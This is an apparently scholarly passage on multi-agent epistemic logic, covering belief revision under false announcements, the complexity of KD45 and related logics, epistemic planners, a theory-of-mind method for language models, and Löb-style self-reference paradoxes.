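Agents can also stay consistent by ignoring what they find unbelievable. Under Steiner's rule, an agent who already believes ¬φ ignores an announcement of φ, and otherwise she accepts it in the usual way. Kooi and Renne call a similar operation "cautious update", and van Ditmarsch calls such agents sceptical.

Suppose agents ignore any announcement that contradicts their beliefs. If Ann falsely believes that it is raining and hears that it is dry, she goes on believing that it is raining. Her beliefs stay consistent, but no later announcement of the truth will correct her mistake. The same rule protects Bob, who correctly believes that it is dry, from the lie that it is raining. The rule cannot protect Bob without also keeping Ann in error, because it depends only on what the agent already believes.

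Scepticism is also more complicated with more than one listener, since one may find an announcement believable when another does not. Van Ditmarsch counts seven distinct actions for two agents. There are eight combinations of whether φ is true, whether Ann rejects it and whether Bob rejects it, but the two in which both reject it count as one because neither agent can tell them apart.

Even an agent who rejects an announcement may have to change other beliefs. Suppose Ann believes that it is dry but thinks that Bob may be undecided. When someone announces that it is raining, she does not accept it, but she now thinks that Bob may have accepted it.

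In the number riddle, a sceptical Bill ignores Anne's claim to know his number and still thinks that she has 2 or 4. But he has reason to favour 2, because if she had 4, she would have known that he could not believe her. The update does not capture this inference, because the inference depends on Anne's reasons for speaking as well as on what she said.

### Revising by plausibility

Someone who learns that she was wrong usually gives up the mistaken belief and keeps most of the others. Johan van Benthem models this by adding a plausibility order to each agent's equivalence relation, as do Baltag and Sonja Smets. The equivalence relation connects the worlds an agent cannot tell apart with her information, and the plausibility order ranks them. She knows what is true at all the worlds in her equivalence class and believes what is true at the most plausible ones.

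Suppose Ann's information leaves open both the dry world w and the rainy world v, and she considers v more plausible. Drawing an arrow from each world to the most plausible worlds in its class gives an arrow from w to v and a loop at v, as in the earlier model. So she believes that it is raining, though she does not know it. When someone announces that it is dry, v disappears, w becomes the most plausible world left, and Ann then believes that it is dry.

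D still holds after a true announcement because of how the model defines belief. The equivalence relation is reflexive and updates preserve reflexivity, so Ann's class still contains the actual world. The order is well-founded, so every non-empty class has a most plausible world, and Ann's beliefs are consistent.

An announcement can also change the ranking without deleting any worlds. Ann then believes that it is dry but still considers rain possible, though less plausible, and she can change her mind again later. This is the safer way to model information that may be false. Van Ditmarsch mentions the film *The Invention of Lying*, whose hero asserts something, denies it, and then asserts it again, and his listeners believe him every time. Changing the ranking keeps their beliefs consistent throughout, whereas ordinary updates would leave them believing everything after the second statement.

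The main cost is that somebody has to supply the ranking. An ordinary KD45 model represents what Ann believes, but not what she would believe if she turned out to be wrong, and a plausibility model has to include this for every agent from the start. The axioms also need an operator for conditional belief, "if φ were true, a would believe ψ". (Another option is to let the contradiction stand for a time, as Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch do with a paraconsistent logic of announcements.)

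Schlögl and colleagues also object that if agents have common knowledge of the model, they know each other's rankings, so changes to those rankings cannot be truly private.

### Private messages that preserve consistency

Their own method constructs private updates for beliefs about other people's beliefs. In their example of the three brothers, it was common belief that none of them had an opinion about p. Loki then led Balder to believe that Thor believes p, that Loki believes p, and that Loki believes that Thor believes p. If one models this as an ordinary private message to Balder, his beliefs become inconsistent, because the message is false at every world he considers possible. Announcing publicly that Balder has these beliefs would make the beliefs of all three brothers inconsistent.

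Schlögl and colleagues start instead from a formula for the desired result, here

B_b(B_t p ∧ B_l(p ∧ B_t p))

and construct an action model from it. There is one action for what actually happens, one for each belief operator in the formula, and one for "nothing happens". Balder's own action has a trivial precondition, because he is to have no opinion about p himself. From there, Thor's arrow leads to an action with precondition p. Loki's arrow leads to another action with precondition p, from which a further arrow for Thor leads to a third. Each of these actions has a loop for the agent whose belief it represents, and every remaining arrow goes to "nothing happens".

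Balder's beliefs stay consistent because no precondition in this action model involves a belief. He had thought that Thor considered both p and ¬p possible. After the update, he thinks that Thor considers only p possible. Loki's and Thor's actual beliefs do not change.

Schlögl and colleagues prove that when a goal gives an agent a belief in some fact, her beliefs still become inconsistent if and only if she previously believed the opposite, and that a corresponding condition holds for beliefs about beliefs. So if Ann believes that it is raining and hears that it is dry, the method does not keep her beliefs consistent. The method also covers only goals that add beliefs. A goal that makes an agent doubt something could contradict what she already believes, and a goal such as "Ann believes p or Bob believes q" could come true in several ways.

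### What a good revision should satisfy

Even without a ranking, one can ask which changes of belief would be reasonable. For a single agent, the usual starting point is the eight AGM postulates, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. Among other things, they require that the agent believe the new information (Success), that she simply add it to her beliefs if it does not conflict with them (Inclusion and Vacuity together), and that her new beliefs be consistent unless the information itself is contradictory (Consistency). Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision in 1997. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, adapt both lists to several agents whose beliefs come from a single Kripke model.

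The set of formulas true at a world is always consistent, even if it contains B_a ⊥, so in this setting the consistency postulate has to be restated in terms of each agent's beliefs. Thielscher and Son split it into two requirements. If Ann revises her beliefs by something that is not contradictory, her new beliefs must be consistent, and everyone else whose beliefs were consistent must keep them consistent.

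The simplest operator they consider, full-meet revision, adds the new belief if it does not conflict with Ann's old ones. If it does, the operator discards the whole model, starts from one where nobody has any opinion about the facts, and adds the new belief to that. It satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates. It also restores consistency to an agent who already believes everything, because she believes the negation of whatever she hears and so the operator always discards the old model. But this also erases other agents' beliefs. When Ann learns that it is dry, Bob, who already believed this, stops believing it.

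Full-meet revision also violates one of the postulates for repeated revision, which requires that if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the result is the same as if the first had never arrived. Suppose Ann has no view on the weather but believes that the shop is open. If she hears only that it is dry, she keeps her belief about the shop. If she first hears a false report of rain, the news that it is dry conflicts with what she now believes, and she loses her belief about the shop.

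A gentler operator alters the worlds that Ann considers possible instead of discarding them. If she believes ¬φ, the operator changes each one just enough to make φ true. After hearing that it is dry, she considers a dry version of her rainy world possible, so she keeps her belief about the shop, and the other agents' beliefs about the facts do not change. But the operator cannot help an agent who considers no world possible, since there is nothing to alter.

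Changing each world separately also loses connections between facts. Suppose Ann believes that it is dry and that the shop is open if and only if the bus is running, but has no view on whether the shop is open or whether the bus is running. If she hears that it is raining, and then that the shop is open, she concludes that the bus is running. If she hears both in one message, she doesn't conclude this, because the operator also turns the world with a closed shop and no bus into one with an open shop and no bus. This difference violates the AGM postulate Subexpansion, although Thielscher and Son state that the operator satisfies all the AGM postulates.

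They also propose a variant that alters worlds even when there is no conflict, and state that it satisfies every postulate on both lists. It has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose Ann has no view on the weather but believes that the shop is open if and only if it is raining. If she then learns that it is raining, she should conclude that the shop is open. The variant changes the world where it is dry and the shop is closed into one where it is raining and the shop is still closed. Ann therefore has no view on whether the shop is open, which violates Vacuity. This result would be right if the weather had just changed, but not if Ann has only learned what it already was.

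The generalised postulates cover only beliefs about facts and revision by one agent at a time. They do not specify what Bob should believe about Ann's beliefs after she changes her mind, and they do not directly cover a public correction, where several listeners may have to revise at once.

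## The computational case for consistent belief

Keeping beliefs consistent takes extra work, whether through sceptical agents, plausibility rankings or revision operators, but people who build reasoning systems have practical reasons to do it. A program that reasons classically from contradictory data gives useless answers, and a program that considers no state of the world possible has no basis for choosing what to do.

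### One contradiction in a knowledge base

A knowledge base is a collection of stored sentences from which a program answers queries. In the classical design, the program answers yes exactly when the query follows logically from the stored sentences. Suppose a hospital's knowledge base contains "Ann is allergic to penicillin" (p) from one nurse and "Ann is not allergic to penicillin" (¬p) from another, and nothing about Bob. Someone asks whether Bob's blood group is A (q). Three lines prove that it is:

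1. p, from the knowledge base.
2. p ∨ q, from line 1.
3. q, from line 2 and the stored sentence ¬p.

The same proof with ¬q in place of q shows that his blood group is not A, so the program answers yes to that too. Charlesworth (2016) describes this as a weakness of formal systems in general, since any inconsistency makes every statement in the system's language deducible. Many theorem provers reach the same result more directly, by adding the negation of the query to the knowledge base and looking for a contradiction. Because this knowledge base is already inconsistent, they find one whatever the query is.

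If we treat the program as an agent that believes whatever follows from its stored sentences, its accessible worlds are the worlds where all those sentences are true. No world makes both of Ann's records true, so the agent is at a dead-end world. D then requires that at least one world make all the stored sentences true.

Logics of degrees of belief need the same requirement. In the logic of Feng and Lakemeyer's *Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing* (2024), an agent's state is a set of probability distributions, and she believes p to degree r if every distribution in the set gives p probability r. If the set were empty, she would believe p to degree 0.1 and also to degree 0.2. Feng and Lakemeyer exclude empty sets, and the full-belief part of their logic then obeys KD45_n.

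All this assumes a program that draws every classical consequence of its data. An ordinary database that only looks up records would return both entries for Ann and still give sensible answers about Bob. Nuel Belnap also designed a four-valued logic for computers in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

### Having something to act on

A cautious agent might choose an action that achieves its goal in every world it considers possible. If it considers no world possible, every action passes this test. In that case, a robot looking for Bob would conclude that going to the kitchen, going to the roof and standing still are all certain to find him.

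A planning program that reasons about other people's beliefs has a related problem. Suppose its goal is that Ann believes the meeting is at noon. If the program uses K45_n, it can reach the goal by telling Ann anything she has already ruled out, because she then believes everything. D excludes such outcomes, but the designer still has to decide how Ann's beliefs change when she hears something she had ruled out.

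Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built D into their belief-desire-intention logics, which they introduced in 1991 to describe agents that act in a changing environment. Each agent has three accessibility relations, which lead to the worlds compatible with its beliefs, its desires and its intentions respectively. Each world is a branching tree of possible futures, so the logic can distinguish what will happen from what the agent could bring about. Belief obeys KD45, while desire and intention obey KD.

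For intentions, D means that an agent who intends φ does not also intend ¬φ, so at least one course of events would fulfil all its intentions. Desires often conflict, as when someone wants both to stay at home and to go to the party. Rao and Georgeff's operator for desire therefore stands for goals, the desires that the agent has chosen to pursue, which must be jointly achievable. Rao and Georgeff leave out the introspection axioms for desire and intention because an agent that intends to mend the roof need not also intend to have that intention.

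D seems easier to defend for computational agents than as a description of human belief. People commonly have conflicting desires, but if a delivery robot is instructed to be in two places at once, someone needs to correct the instructions.

### What consistency costs

These logics are useful to a program only if it can reason in them with a reasonable amount of time and memory. The usual measure is the difficulty of the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a given formula is true at some world of some model of the logic. A satisfiability test can also determine whether φ is a theorem, because φ is a theorem exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable.

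Computer scientists sort such problems into classes by how the resources needed grow with the length of the formula:

- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in a time that grows like some fixed power of the length.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time.

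Each class includes the one before it, and most computer scientists conjecture that each is strictly larger. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it. Satisfiability for propositional logic without belief operators is NP-complete.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses settled the main cases for knowledge and belief in a 1992 paper, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) collects the results. Their list does not include KD, but Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that every logic between K and S4, including KD, is PSPACE-hard. Every entry below means "complete for this class".

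| Logic | One agent | Two or more agents | Two or more agents, with common belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| KD | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| K45 | NP | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| KD45 | NP | PSPACE | EXPTIME |

Reasoning about the beliefs of one introspective agent is therefore no harder, in this sense, than propositional logic. Adding an operator for distributed belief doesn't change any of the complexity classes. Combining belief with other attitudes also adds little complexity. Dziubiński and co-authors study TEAMLOG, a logic of teamwork that covers individual and collective attitudes up to collective intention. Its individual part is PSPACE-complete, like a logic with a single operator, and the full system is EXPTIME-complete.

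### Why one agent needs few worlds

The result for one-agent KD45 depends on showing that every satisfiable formula is true in some small model. Suppose φ is true at a world w of a KD45 model. As *Reasoning About Knowledge* shows, only w and the non-empty cluster C of worlds accessible from it matter. We can then discard most of C:

1. Since the agent has the same beliefs at w and throughout C, each subformula of φ of the form Bψ is either true at all these worlds or false at all of them.
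2. For each Bψ that is false, choose a world in C where ψ is false.
3. Delete every world except w and the chosen ones. If there were none to choose, keep any one world from C.
4. Every subformula of φ keeps its truth value at the remaining worlds. If Bψ was true, ψ was true throughout C, so it is true at whatever is left of C. If Bψ was false, the world chosen for it is still there.

For example, take the formula ¬p ∧ Bp ∧ ¬Bq ∧ ¬B¬q, which means that it is dry, Ann believes that it is raining, and she has no view on whether the shop is open. The original model might have thousands of worlds that differ in facts the formula doesn't mention, such as who won the election. We keep only w, one rainy world where the shop is closed, and one rainy world where it is open.

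The model needs at most |φ| worlds, where |φ| is the length of φ. A program can therefore guess a model of that size and check it in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. It is NP-complete because it includes propositional satisfiability. The general method that Fagin and colleagues give for several agents may need 2^|φ| worlds. For a formula of length 20, that is over a million worlds instead of at most 20.

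D matters only in step 3, which keeps one world of C even if no subformula requires any. In K45 one could delete all of C in that case.

### What D itself adds

Adding D to K or to K45 never changes the complexity class in the table, which suggests that D adds very little difficulty. For one agent with both introspection axioms, D can be handled by adding the short formula ¬B⊥. A formula φ is satisfiable in KD45 exactly when φ ∧ ¬B⊥ is satisfiable in K45, because no arrow in a K45 model leads to a dead end.

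Without introspection, D adds one test per agent at each world. A standard procedure for K searches for a model by building outwards from a starting world. Whenever the formula requires that Ann does not believe ψ, the procedure adds an accessible world where ψ is false and everything she believes is true. If the formula specifies only things she does believe, the procedure adds no accessible worlds for her, so Bp ∧ B¬p is satisfiable in K. The procedure for KD must still add one world where everything she believes is true, and it rejects this formula because no world satisfies both p and ¬p.

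Negative introspection makes a much larger difference, but only when there is a single agent. In K, a short formula may be true only in models that branch like a tree, with two kinds of world accessible from the start, two more from each of those, and so on. After twenty levels there are 2^20 branches. A program can explore them one at a time using little memory, but this may take exponential time. In KD45 with one agent, the branching stops after the first level, because every world accessible from the start has the same accessible worlds as the start. Positive introspection alone does not stop the branching, and S4, which has axiom 4 but not axiom 5, is PSPACE-complete even for one agent.

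The tree returns with a second agent, because Ann can consider several worlds possible, Bob can consider several more possible at each of those, and so on. This fits Ding and Holliday's result that the introspection axioms add nothing to formulas that alternate between agents. KD45_n and KD_n therefore agree on these formulas and give rise to the same trees.

Adding common belief makes the problem harder still, because common belief concerns paths of any length. In K and KD, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete even with one agent. In KD45, common belief for one agent is the same as that agent's belief, so the complexity increases only when there are at least two agents.

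D adds little computational difficulty, but the advantage its defenders describe depends on also restricting the form of the beliefs. With suitable restrictions, D makes it very simple to check consistency, which is hard in general.

### Planning with nested literals

A planning program may examine thousands of situations before it reaches its goal, so it needs a fast way to store and compare them. When the goals concern beliefs, each situation includes what every agent believes about the others.

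Gerhard Lakemeyer and Yves Lespérance introduced proper epistemic knowledge bases for this purpose in 2012, and Christian Muise and co-authors built a planner on them in 2015. Such a knowledge base may contain only nested literals, which are formulas built from a single atom with negations and belief operators, without "and" or "or". An example is B_a ¬B_b p ("Ann believes that Bob does not believe p").

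Suppose that an action brings about B_a B_b p. By D for each agent, with K and necessitation, three weaker nested literals follow:

- B_a ¬B_b ¬p: Ann believes that Bob does not believe ¬p.
- ¬B_a ¬B_b p: Ann does not believe that Bob lacks the belief p.
- ¬B_a B_b ¬p: Ann does not believe that Bob believes ¬p.

The planner adds these three and deletes the negations of all four. For instance, it deletes B_a B_b ¬p if that was in the knowledge base. These effects can be listed in advance, so Muise and co-authors could translate the whole problem into ordinary planning, with each nested literal as a separate yes-or-no fact. Existing planners could then solve it without any support for epistemic logic.

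Under D, a set of nested literals is inconsistent only if one of them implies the negation of another, so the program only has to compare pairs. Comparing pairs is enough because a nested literal cannot express a connection between facts. Ann's three beliefs about the rain and the match were inconsistent although no two of them conflicted, but one of them contained "if", so it cannot be written as a nested literal.

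Losing such beliefs is a serious restriction. For example, the planner cannot represent Ann's belief that the window or the door is open when she has no idea which. The number of literals also grows quickly with depth. With three agents, each operator in a chain can be "believes" or "considers possible" for any agent, which gives six choices at each level. With nine atoms, there are 2 × 9 × (1 + 6 + 36) = 774 literals up to depth two and 4,662 up to depth three.

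### A planner for all of KD45

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) describe the planner MEPK in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change*. It accepts arbitrary formulas of KD45_n and produces plans that branch on what the agents observe. In one example, two agents stand in the middle of three rooms, and each has to find out which of the other two rooms holds a particular box. Agent 1 first moves left and checks for her box. If she finds it, agent 2 goes right to look for his own. If not, she knows hers is on the right, so she checks whether agent 2's box is in the left room and tells him.

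MEPK stores beliefs as lists of possibilities. For a set of formulas Φ, the formula ∇_a Φ means that agent a believes at least one member of Φ is true and considers each member possible. If Ann believes that it is raining and has no view on whether the shop is open, Φ contains "it is raining and the shop is open" and "it is raining and the shop is closed". The members of Φ can describe other agents' beliefs in the same way, but they cannot directly describe Ann's own.

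A description in this form is satisfiable exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The part about facts is consistent.
2. No agent's list of possibilities is empty.
3. Every possibility on every list is itself satisfiable.

Condition 2 expresses axiom D, since an empty list would mean that Ann believes ⊥, which K45 allows. A program can check all three conditions quickly by working through the lists from the outside in. The hard part is translating a formula into this form, which can make it exponentially longer. Checking whether two descriptions are equivalent is also hard in general, so MEPK uses a stricter test that is quick but misses some equivalent pairs.

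MEPK also preserves consistency when beliefs change. When an agent observes something incompatible with every possibility on her list, the program revises each possibility to fit the observation. Huang and colleagues prove that if the old description and the new information are both satisfiable, so is the result. The product updates of dynamic epistemic logic, by contrast, can delete an agent's last accessible world.

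They compared MEPK with Muise's planner on two tasks. In the corridor task, an agent has to pass on information so that only some of the other agents learn it. In the grapevine task, guests in a villa share secrets with only some of the other guests. The times are total times in seconds.

| Task | Agents | Depth of nesting | MEPK | Muise's planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, four rooms | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
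| Corridor, four rooms | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Corridor, four rooms | 7 | 1 | 13.88 | 0.20 |
| Grapevine, two rooms | 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Grapevine, two rooms | 4 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Grapevine, two rooms | 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.82 |

MEPK was faster except with seven agents, where it spent only 0.05 seconds searching and the rest preparing the problem. Muise's planner also spent most of its time on translation, and in the last row its search took only 0.29 of the 1.82 seconds. On the largest task, MEPK took 77 seconds and a third planner, by Kominis and Geffner, took 2,116, but MEPK was slower than that planner on two of the smallest tasks. Huang and colleagues overlook these two tasks when they name the seven-agent corridor as the only exception.

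These problems are small, and solving times can rise abruptly. In a card game where agents question each other about their cards, MEPK took 0.02 seconds with four agents and 28 seconds with five. It also cannot represent common belief in general. It can represent only fixed facts that everyone commonly believes, and it approximates other common beliefs with a few levels of nesting.

### Consistent characters in stories

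*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) introduces RecToM, a method for language models that guarantees D in a simpler way. RecToM answers theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character in a story believes, or what one character thinks another believes. It has a language model turn the story into a sequence of states, each a list of facts. To answer "Where does Alice think Bob will look?", it constructs the story as Alice saw it, filling gaps with what she last believed, and then constructs Bob's version from hers. The answer is whatever is true at the end of Bob's version.

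Lei and colleagues define "Alice believes φ" as "φ is true in the version constructed for Alice", and show that this operator satisfies KD45. D holds because each version ends in a single state, in which any fact not on the list counts as false, so a fact and its negation cannot both be true. Having a single state also implies the converse of D, that Alice believes either φ or ¬φ for every φ, so a character in RecToM is never undecided, though it can be wrong. This is a serious limitation for modelling people, although it does little harm in stories about where someone left an object.

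Using GPT-5.4, RecToM correctly answered each of 400 questions from the Hi-ToM benchmark, with up to four levels of nesting. The best rival method answered 90.25% correctly, and ordinary step-by-step prompting 77.75%. On FanToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave, RecToM scored 97.5%. Its remaining mistakes were mainly about who had heard what, such as treating someone who arrived late as having heard the whole conversation. The KD45 proof doesn't rule out such mistakes, because a consistent version of the story can still be wrong.

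### The cost of checking everything

The main computational objection to D is that no agent can be sure of meeting it. Testing whether a set of propositional sentences is consistent is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture that none exists is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. If the sentences can contain quantifiers such as "everyone" and "someone", no program can decide consistency in every case, however long it runs.

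In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagines a computer that tests beliefs for consistency with a truth table, checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions.

1. A proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, and light travels 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. So each line takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.
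2. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The computer can therefore check about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines.
3. A truth table for n independent propositions has 2ⁿ lines. For 137 propositions that is about 1.7 × 10⁴¹, which just fits.
4. For 138 propositions it is about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, which doesn't.

Anyone has far more than 138 beliefs, and even a computer a thousand times faster could check only ten more propositions. Cherniak concludes that consistency cannot be a condition on being a rational agent. In earlier work on human memory, Cherniak (1983) had proposed replacing ideal rationality with minimal rationality, which takes account of how people store and forget things. On this view, an agent has to eliminate some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs but need not eliminate them all.

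The calculation overstates the difficulty, because truth tables are about the slowest way to test for consistency. Modern satisfiability programs routinely solve industrial problems with many thousands of variables by exploiting the structure of those problems. Most of a person's beliefs are also unconnected, so she can check her beliefs about the shop without considering those about penicillin. The general point still holds, because some cases remain hard and an agent cannot count on avoiding them.

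This point applies to K as much as to D, however. An agent who believes every consequence of her beliefs has to solve an equally hard problem to find out whether she believes a given sentence, so giving up D and keeping K would not make her task easier. If we instead give up K and require only that her list of beliefs never contain both a sentence and its negation, she can check each new belief with a single look-up. Simon Evnine argues against Cherniak, in *The Universality of Logic*, that every rational creature has some logical abilities, so no account of what a creature finds difficult may treat those abilities as beyond it. Recognising that "it is raining" and "it is not raining" conflict would be a natural candidate, but finding a contradiction among 138 propositions clearly is not.

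### Keeping separate contexts

Truth-maintenance systems, a practical response from artificial intelligence, record a program's reasons for each belief. When Jon Doyle's 1979 system finds a contradiction, it traces the reasons back to the assumptions responsible and withdraws one of them, along with any belief that has no other support. The program works with one set of beliefs at a time.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 keeps all the alternatives. It labels each sentence with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. In the hospital example, there might be three assumptions:

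- M: Monday's nurse was right, which supports "Ann is allergic".
- T: Tuesday's nurse was right, which supports "Ann is not allergic".
- L: the laboratory report is reliable, which supports "Bob's blood group is A".

Since M and T together yield a contradiction, the system records {M, T} as a "nogood" and never draws conclusions from any set that includes both. The earlier proof about Bob's blood group therefore fails, because line 3 needs both M and T. The two largest remaining contexts are {M, L} and {T, L}. Bob's blood group is A in both. Ann is allergic in one and not in the other, and a doctor can ask what follows in each case.

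Each context satisfies D, but the system holds p in one context and ¬p in another, with p ∧ ¬p in neither. Agglomeration fails across contexts, much as it does for groups under bold distributed belief.

Cherniak's problem remains, since n assumptions have 2ⁿ subsets and a label can become very long. De Kleer's basic system keeps each step fast by allowing only rules of the form "if these sentences hold, then so does that one". It can therefore miss contradictions that only reasoning by cases reveals, so it may treat an inconsistent context as consistent.

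## Agents that reason about their own consistency

Every agent in KD45 believes that she is consistent, which is expressed by the formula B¬B⊥. This formula follows from axiom 5, as shown earlier, and also from D by necessitation. The belief leads to no contradiction in the models considered so far, but if the agent's language can refer to itself, she can derive a contradiction from it.

### Löb's theorem

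Let G be the sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence". It is true exactly when she does not believe it, so G ↔ ¬BG. More generally, a language might contain, for any φ, a sentence ψ meaning "if Ann believes this sentence, then φ":

ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ)

Such a ψ is a Löb sentence, after Martin Löb, who in 1955 answered a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. G is the case where φ is ⊥. Löb's theorem, applied to belief, is the formula

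B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ

Suppose Ann believes that if she believes the shop is open, then it is open. By Löb's theorem, she also believes that the shop is open, whatever her evidence.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists four conditions for Löb's theorem: a Löb sentence, axiom K, axiom 4 and necessitation. A short proof uses all four.

1. The Löb sentence gives ψ → (Bψ → φ). By necessitation and K, Bψ → B(Bψ → φ).
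2. By K again, Bψ → (BBψ → Bφ).
3. Axiom 4 gives Bψ → BBψ, so Bψ → Bφ.
4. Now suppose that Ann believes Bφ → φ. By necessitation she believes line 3 too, so she believes Bψ → φ.
5. That is equivalent to ψ, so she believes ψ.
6. By line 3, she believes φ.

Adding D leads to a contradiction in four more lines.

1. ¬B⊥, by D.
2. B¬B⊥, by necessitation.
3. B(B⊥ → ⊥), which is line 2 rewritten.
4. B⊥, by Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ.

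Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, so the logic itself is inconsistent. Ahrenbach calls this the "Consistency Disaster". Deleting D from KD45 doesn't prevent line 4, because axiom 5 also gives line 2. K45 with Löb sentences is consistent, but every agent in it believes everything.

The argument mirrors Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If B is read as "the system proves", Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ gives ¬B⊥ → ¬B¬B⊥, which is Gödel's result. For example, the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but their consistency cannot be proved from them. KD45, by contrast, requires Ann both to be consistent and to believe that she is.

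### Smullyan's reasoners

Raymond Smullyan brought these results into the theory of belief with *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986). In Ahrenbach's account, Smullyan saw a complete parallel between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. His book *Forever Undecided* presents the theorems as puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

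Suppose a native of the island tells Ann, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be "the native is a knight". Given the rules of the island, k ↔ ¬Bk, so k is like G, although no sentence refers to itself. Suppose also that Ann accepts the rules, and so believes k ↔ ¬Bk, and that she has both positive and negative introspection.

- If she believes k, she infers that she does not believe it. By axiom 4 she also believes that she does, so her beliefs are inconsistent.
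- If she does not believe k, then by axiom 5 she believes that she doesn't. She infers k, so she believes it after all.

Suppose Ann believes k ↔ ¬Bk, where Bk means that Ann believes k. If she believes k, her beliefs are inconsistent. If she doesn't, then by negative introspection she believes ¬Bk, and so she believes k, which is a contradiction. A KD45 agent therefore cannot believe k ↔ ¬Bk even when it is true, just as she cannot believe a true Moore sentence. The logic stays consistent unless such an equivalence is a theorem, in which case necessitation requires Ann to believe it.

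Smullyan sorts reasoners by how they regard their own beliefs. A conceited reasoner believes Bφ → φ for every φ. A modest one believes Bφ → φ only if she believes φ. Ann is modest if her beliefs satisfy Löb's theorem and conceited if they satisfy K45. A reasoner who is both believes everything.

Much weaker forms of self-trust can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if she believes φ whenever she believes that she believes it. Suppose Ann is stable, believes that she is, and meets Löb's four conditions. She then believes BBφ → Bφ, so by Löb's theorem, with Bφ in place of φ, she believes Bφ. Because she is stable, she also believes φ. This holds for every φ, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

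### Belief as a predicate of sentences

So far belief has been an operator, which turns a formula φ into the formula Bφ. Belief can also be treated as a predicate, Bel('φ'), which applies to the name of a sentence much as "is long" does. In a language with enough arithmetic, numbers can serve as names of sentences. For any predicate, Gödel's method then produces a sentence equivalent to the claim that the predicate applies to that same sentence.

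Richard Montague proved in 1963 that treating necessity as a predicate of sentences leads to inconsistency if the language allows self-reference and the predicate obeys standard modal principles. The same theorem covers knowledge. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) gives a short proof, which starts from a sentence R equivalent to "Ann does not know R".

1. If Ann knew R, then R would be true, by axiom T, and so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know R.
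2. But that is what R amounts to, so R is a theorem.
3. By necessitation she knows R, which contradicts line 1.

The proof needs only T and necessitation, not K or introspection. *A new modal liar* (Parent 2016) describes Montague's argument as the main reason the operator treatment became standard.

Montague's theorem does not apply to belief because beliefs can be false, but Richmond Thomason proved a related result for belief in 1980. As Perlis presents it, an agent who believes a suitable theory of arithmetic believes every sentence if her beliefs satisfy four conditions: she believes all valid sentences, her beliefs obey K, they obey axiom 4, and she believes Bel('φ') → φ for each φ. The last condition is called conceit. K45 proves the corresponding formula for its belief operator, so Thomason's theorem applies to K45 once one rewrites belief as a predicate.

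As *Namely-Riders* recounts, Thomason concluded from this that representational theories of mind such as Jerry Fodor's, on which believing involves sentence-like objects in the mind, are inconsistent when fully worked out. That conclusion seems hasty, because the theorem assumes an agent who believes every valid sentence and trusts all her beliefs, and a representational theory of real minds need not include either assumption. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, likewise argues that the paradoxes do not justify philosophers' neglect of the predicate approach.

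### Does KD45 contain such sentences?

KD45 in its usual form is consistent, since all its axioms hold in a model with one world that accesses itself. The island argument also shows that KD45 proves ¬B(φ ↔ ¬Bφ) for every formula φ. If φ ↔ ¬Bφ were a theorem for some φ, necessitation would give B(φ ↔ ¬Bφ), a contradiction. Ahrenbach's "disaster" therefore arises only when something is added to KD45, such as an equivalence of this form.

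Whether belief is treated as an operator or a predicate, the risk of paradox depends on how much the language can express. Perlis shows that modal logics are as vulnerable as predicate theories once they can express substitution within their own sentences. Parent argues that a liar-like paradox arises for the operator view without the necessitation rule. Caie keeps belief as an operator and needs only a truth predicate and a name for one sentence, "I don't believe that this sentence is true", to produce a paradox.

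Perlis argues that a language for everyday reasoning must let speakers talk about their own words and about replacing one with another. For example, someone who refers to a man as "Mr. Smith" needs this to explain why she didn't call him "John". Ahrenbach similarly thinks that a logic without Löb sentences cannot model human-like agents.

Ahrenbach also offers a second argument, that many epistemic logics already contain self-reference in the form of common knowledge. If Cφ means that φ is common knowledge, then

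Cφ ↔ (φ ∧ everyone knows Cφ)

and Cφ appears on both sides. But it appears in a different way from ψ in a Löb sentence. Here it is positive: making Cφ true at more worlds can only make the right-hand side true at more worlds. One can therefore always find a solution. Start with all worlds, delete those where the right-hand side fails, and repeat without end. The worlds that survive every round satisfy the equivalence.

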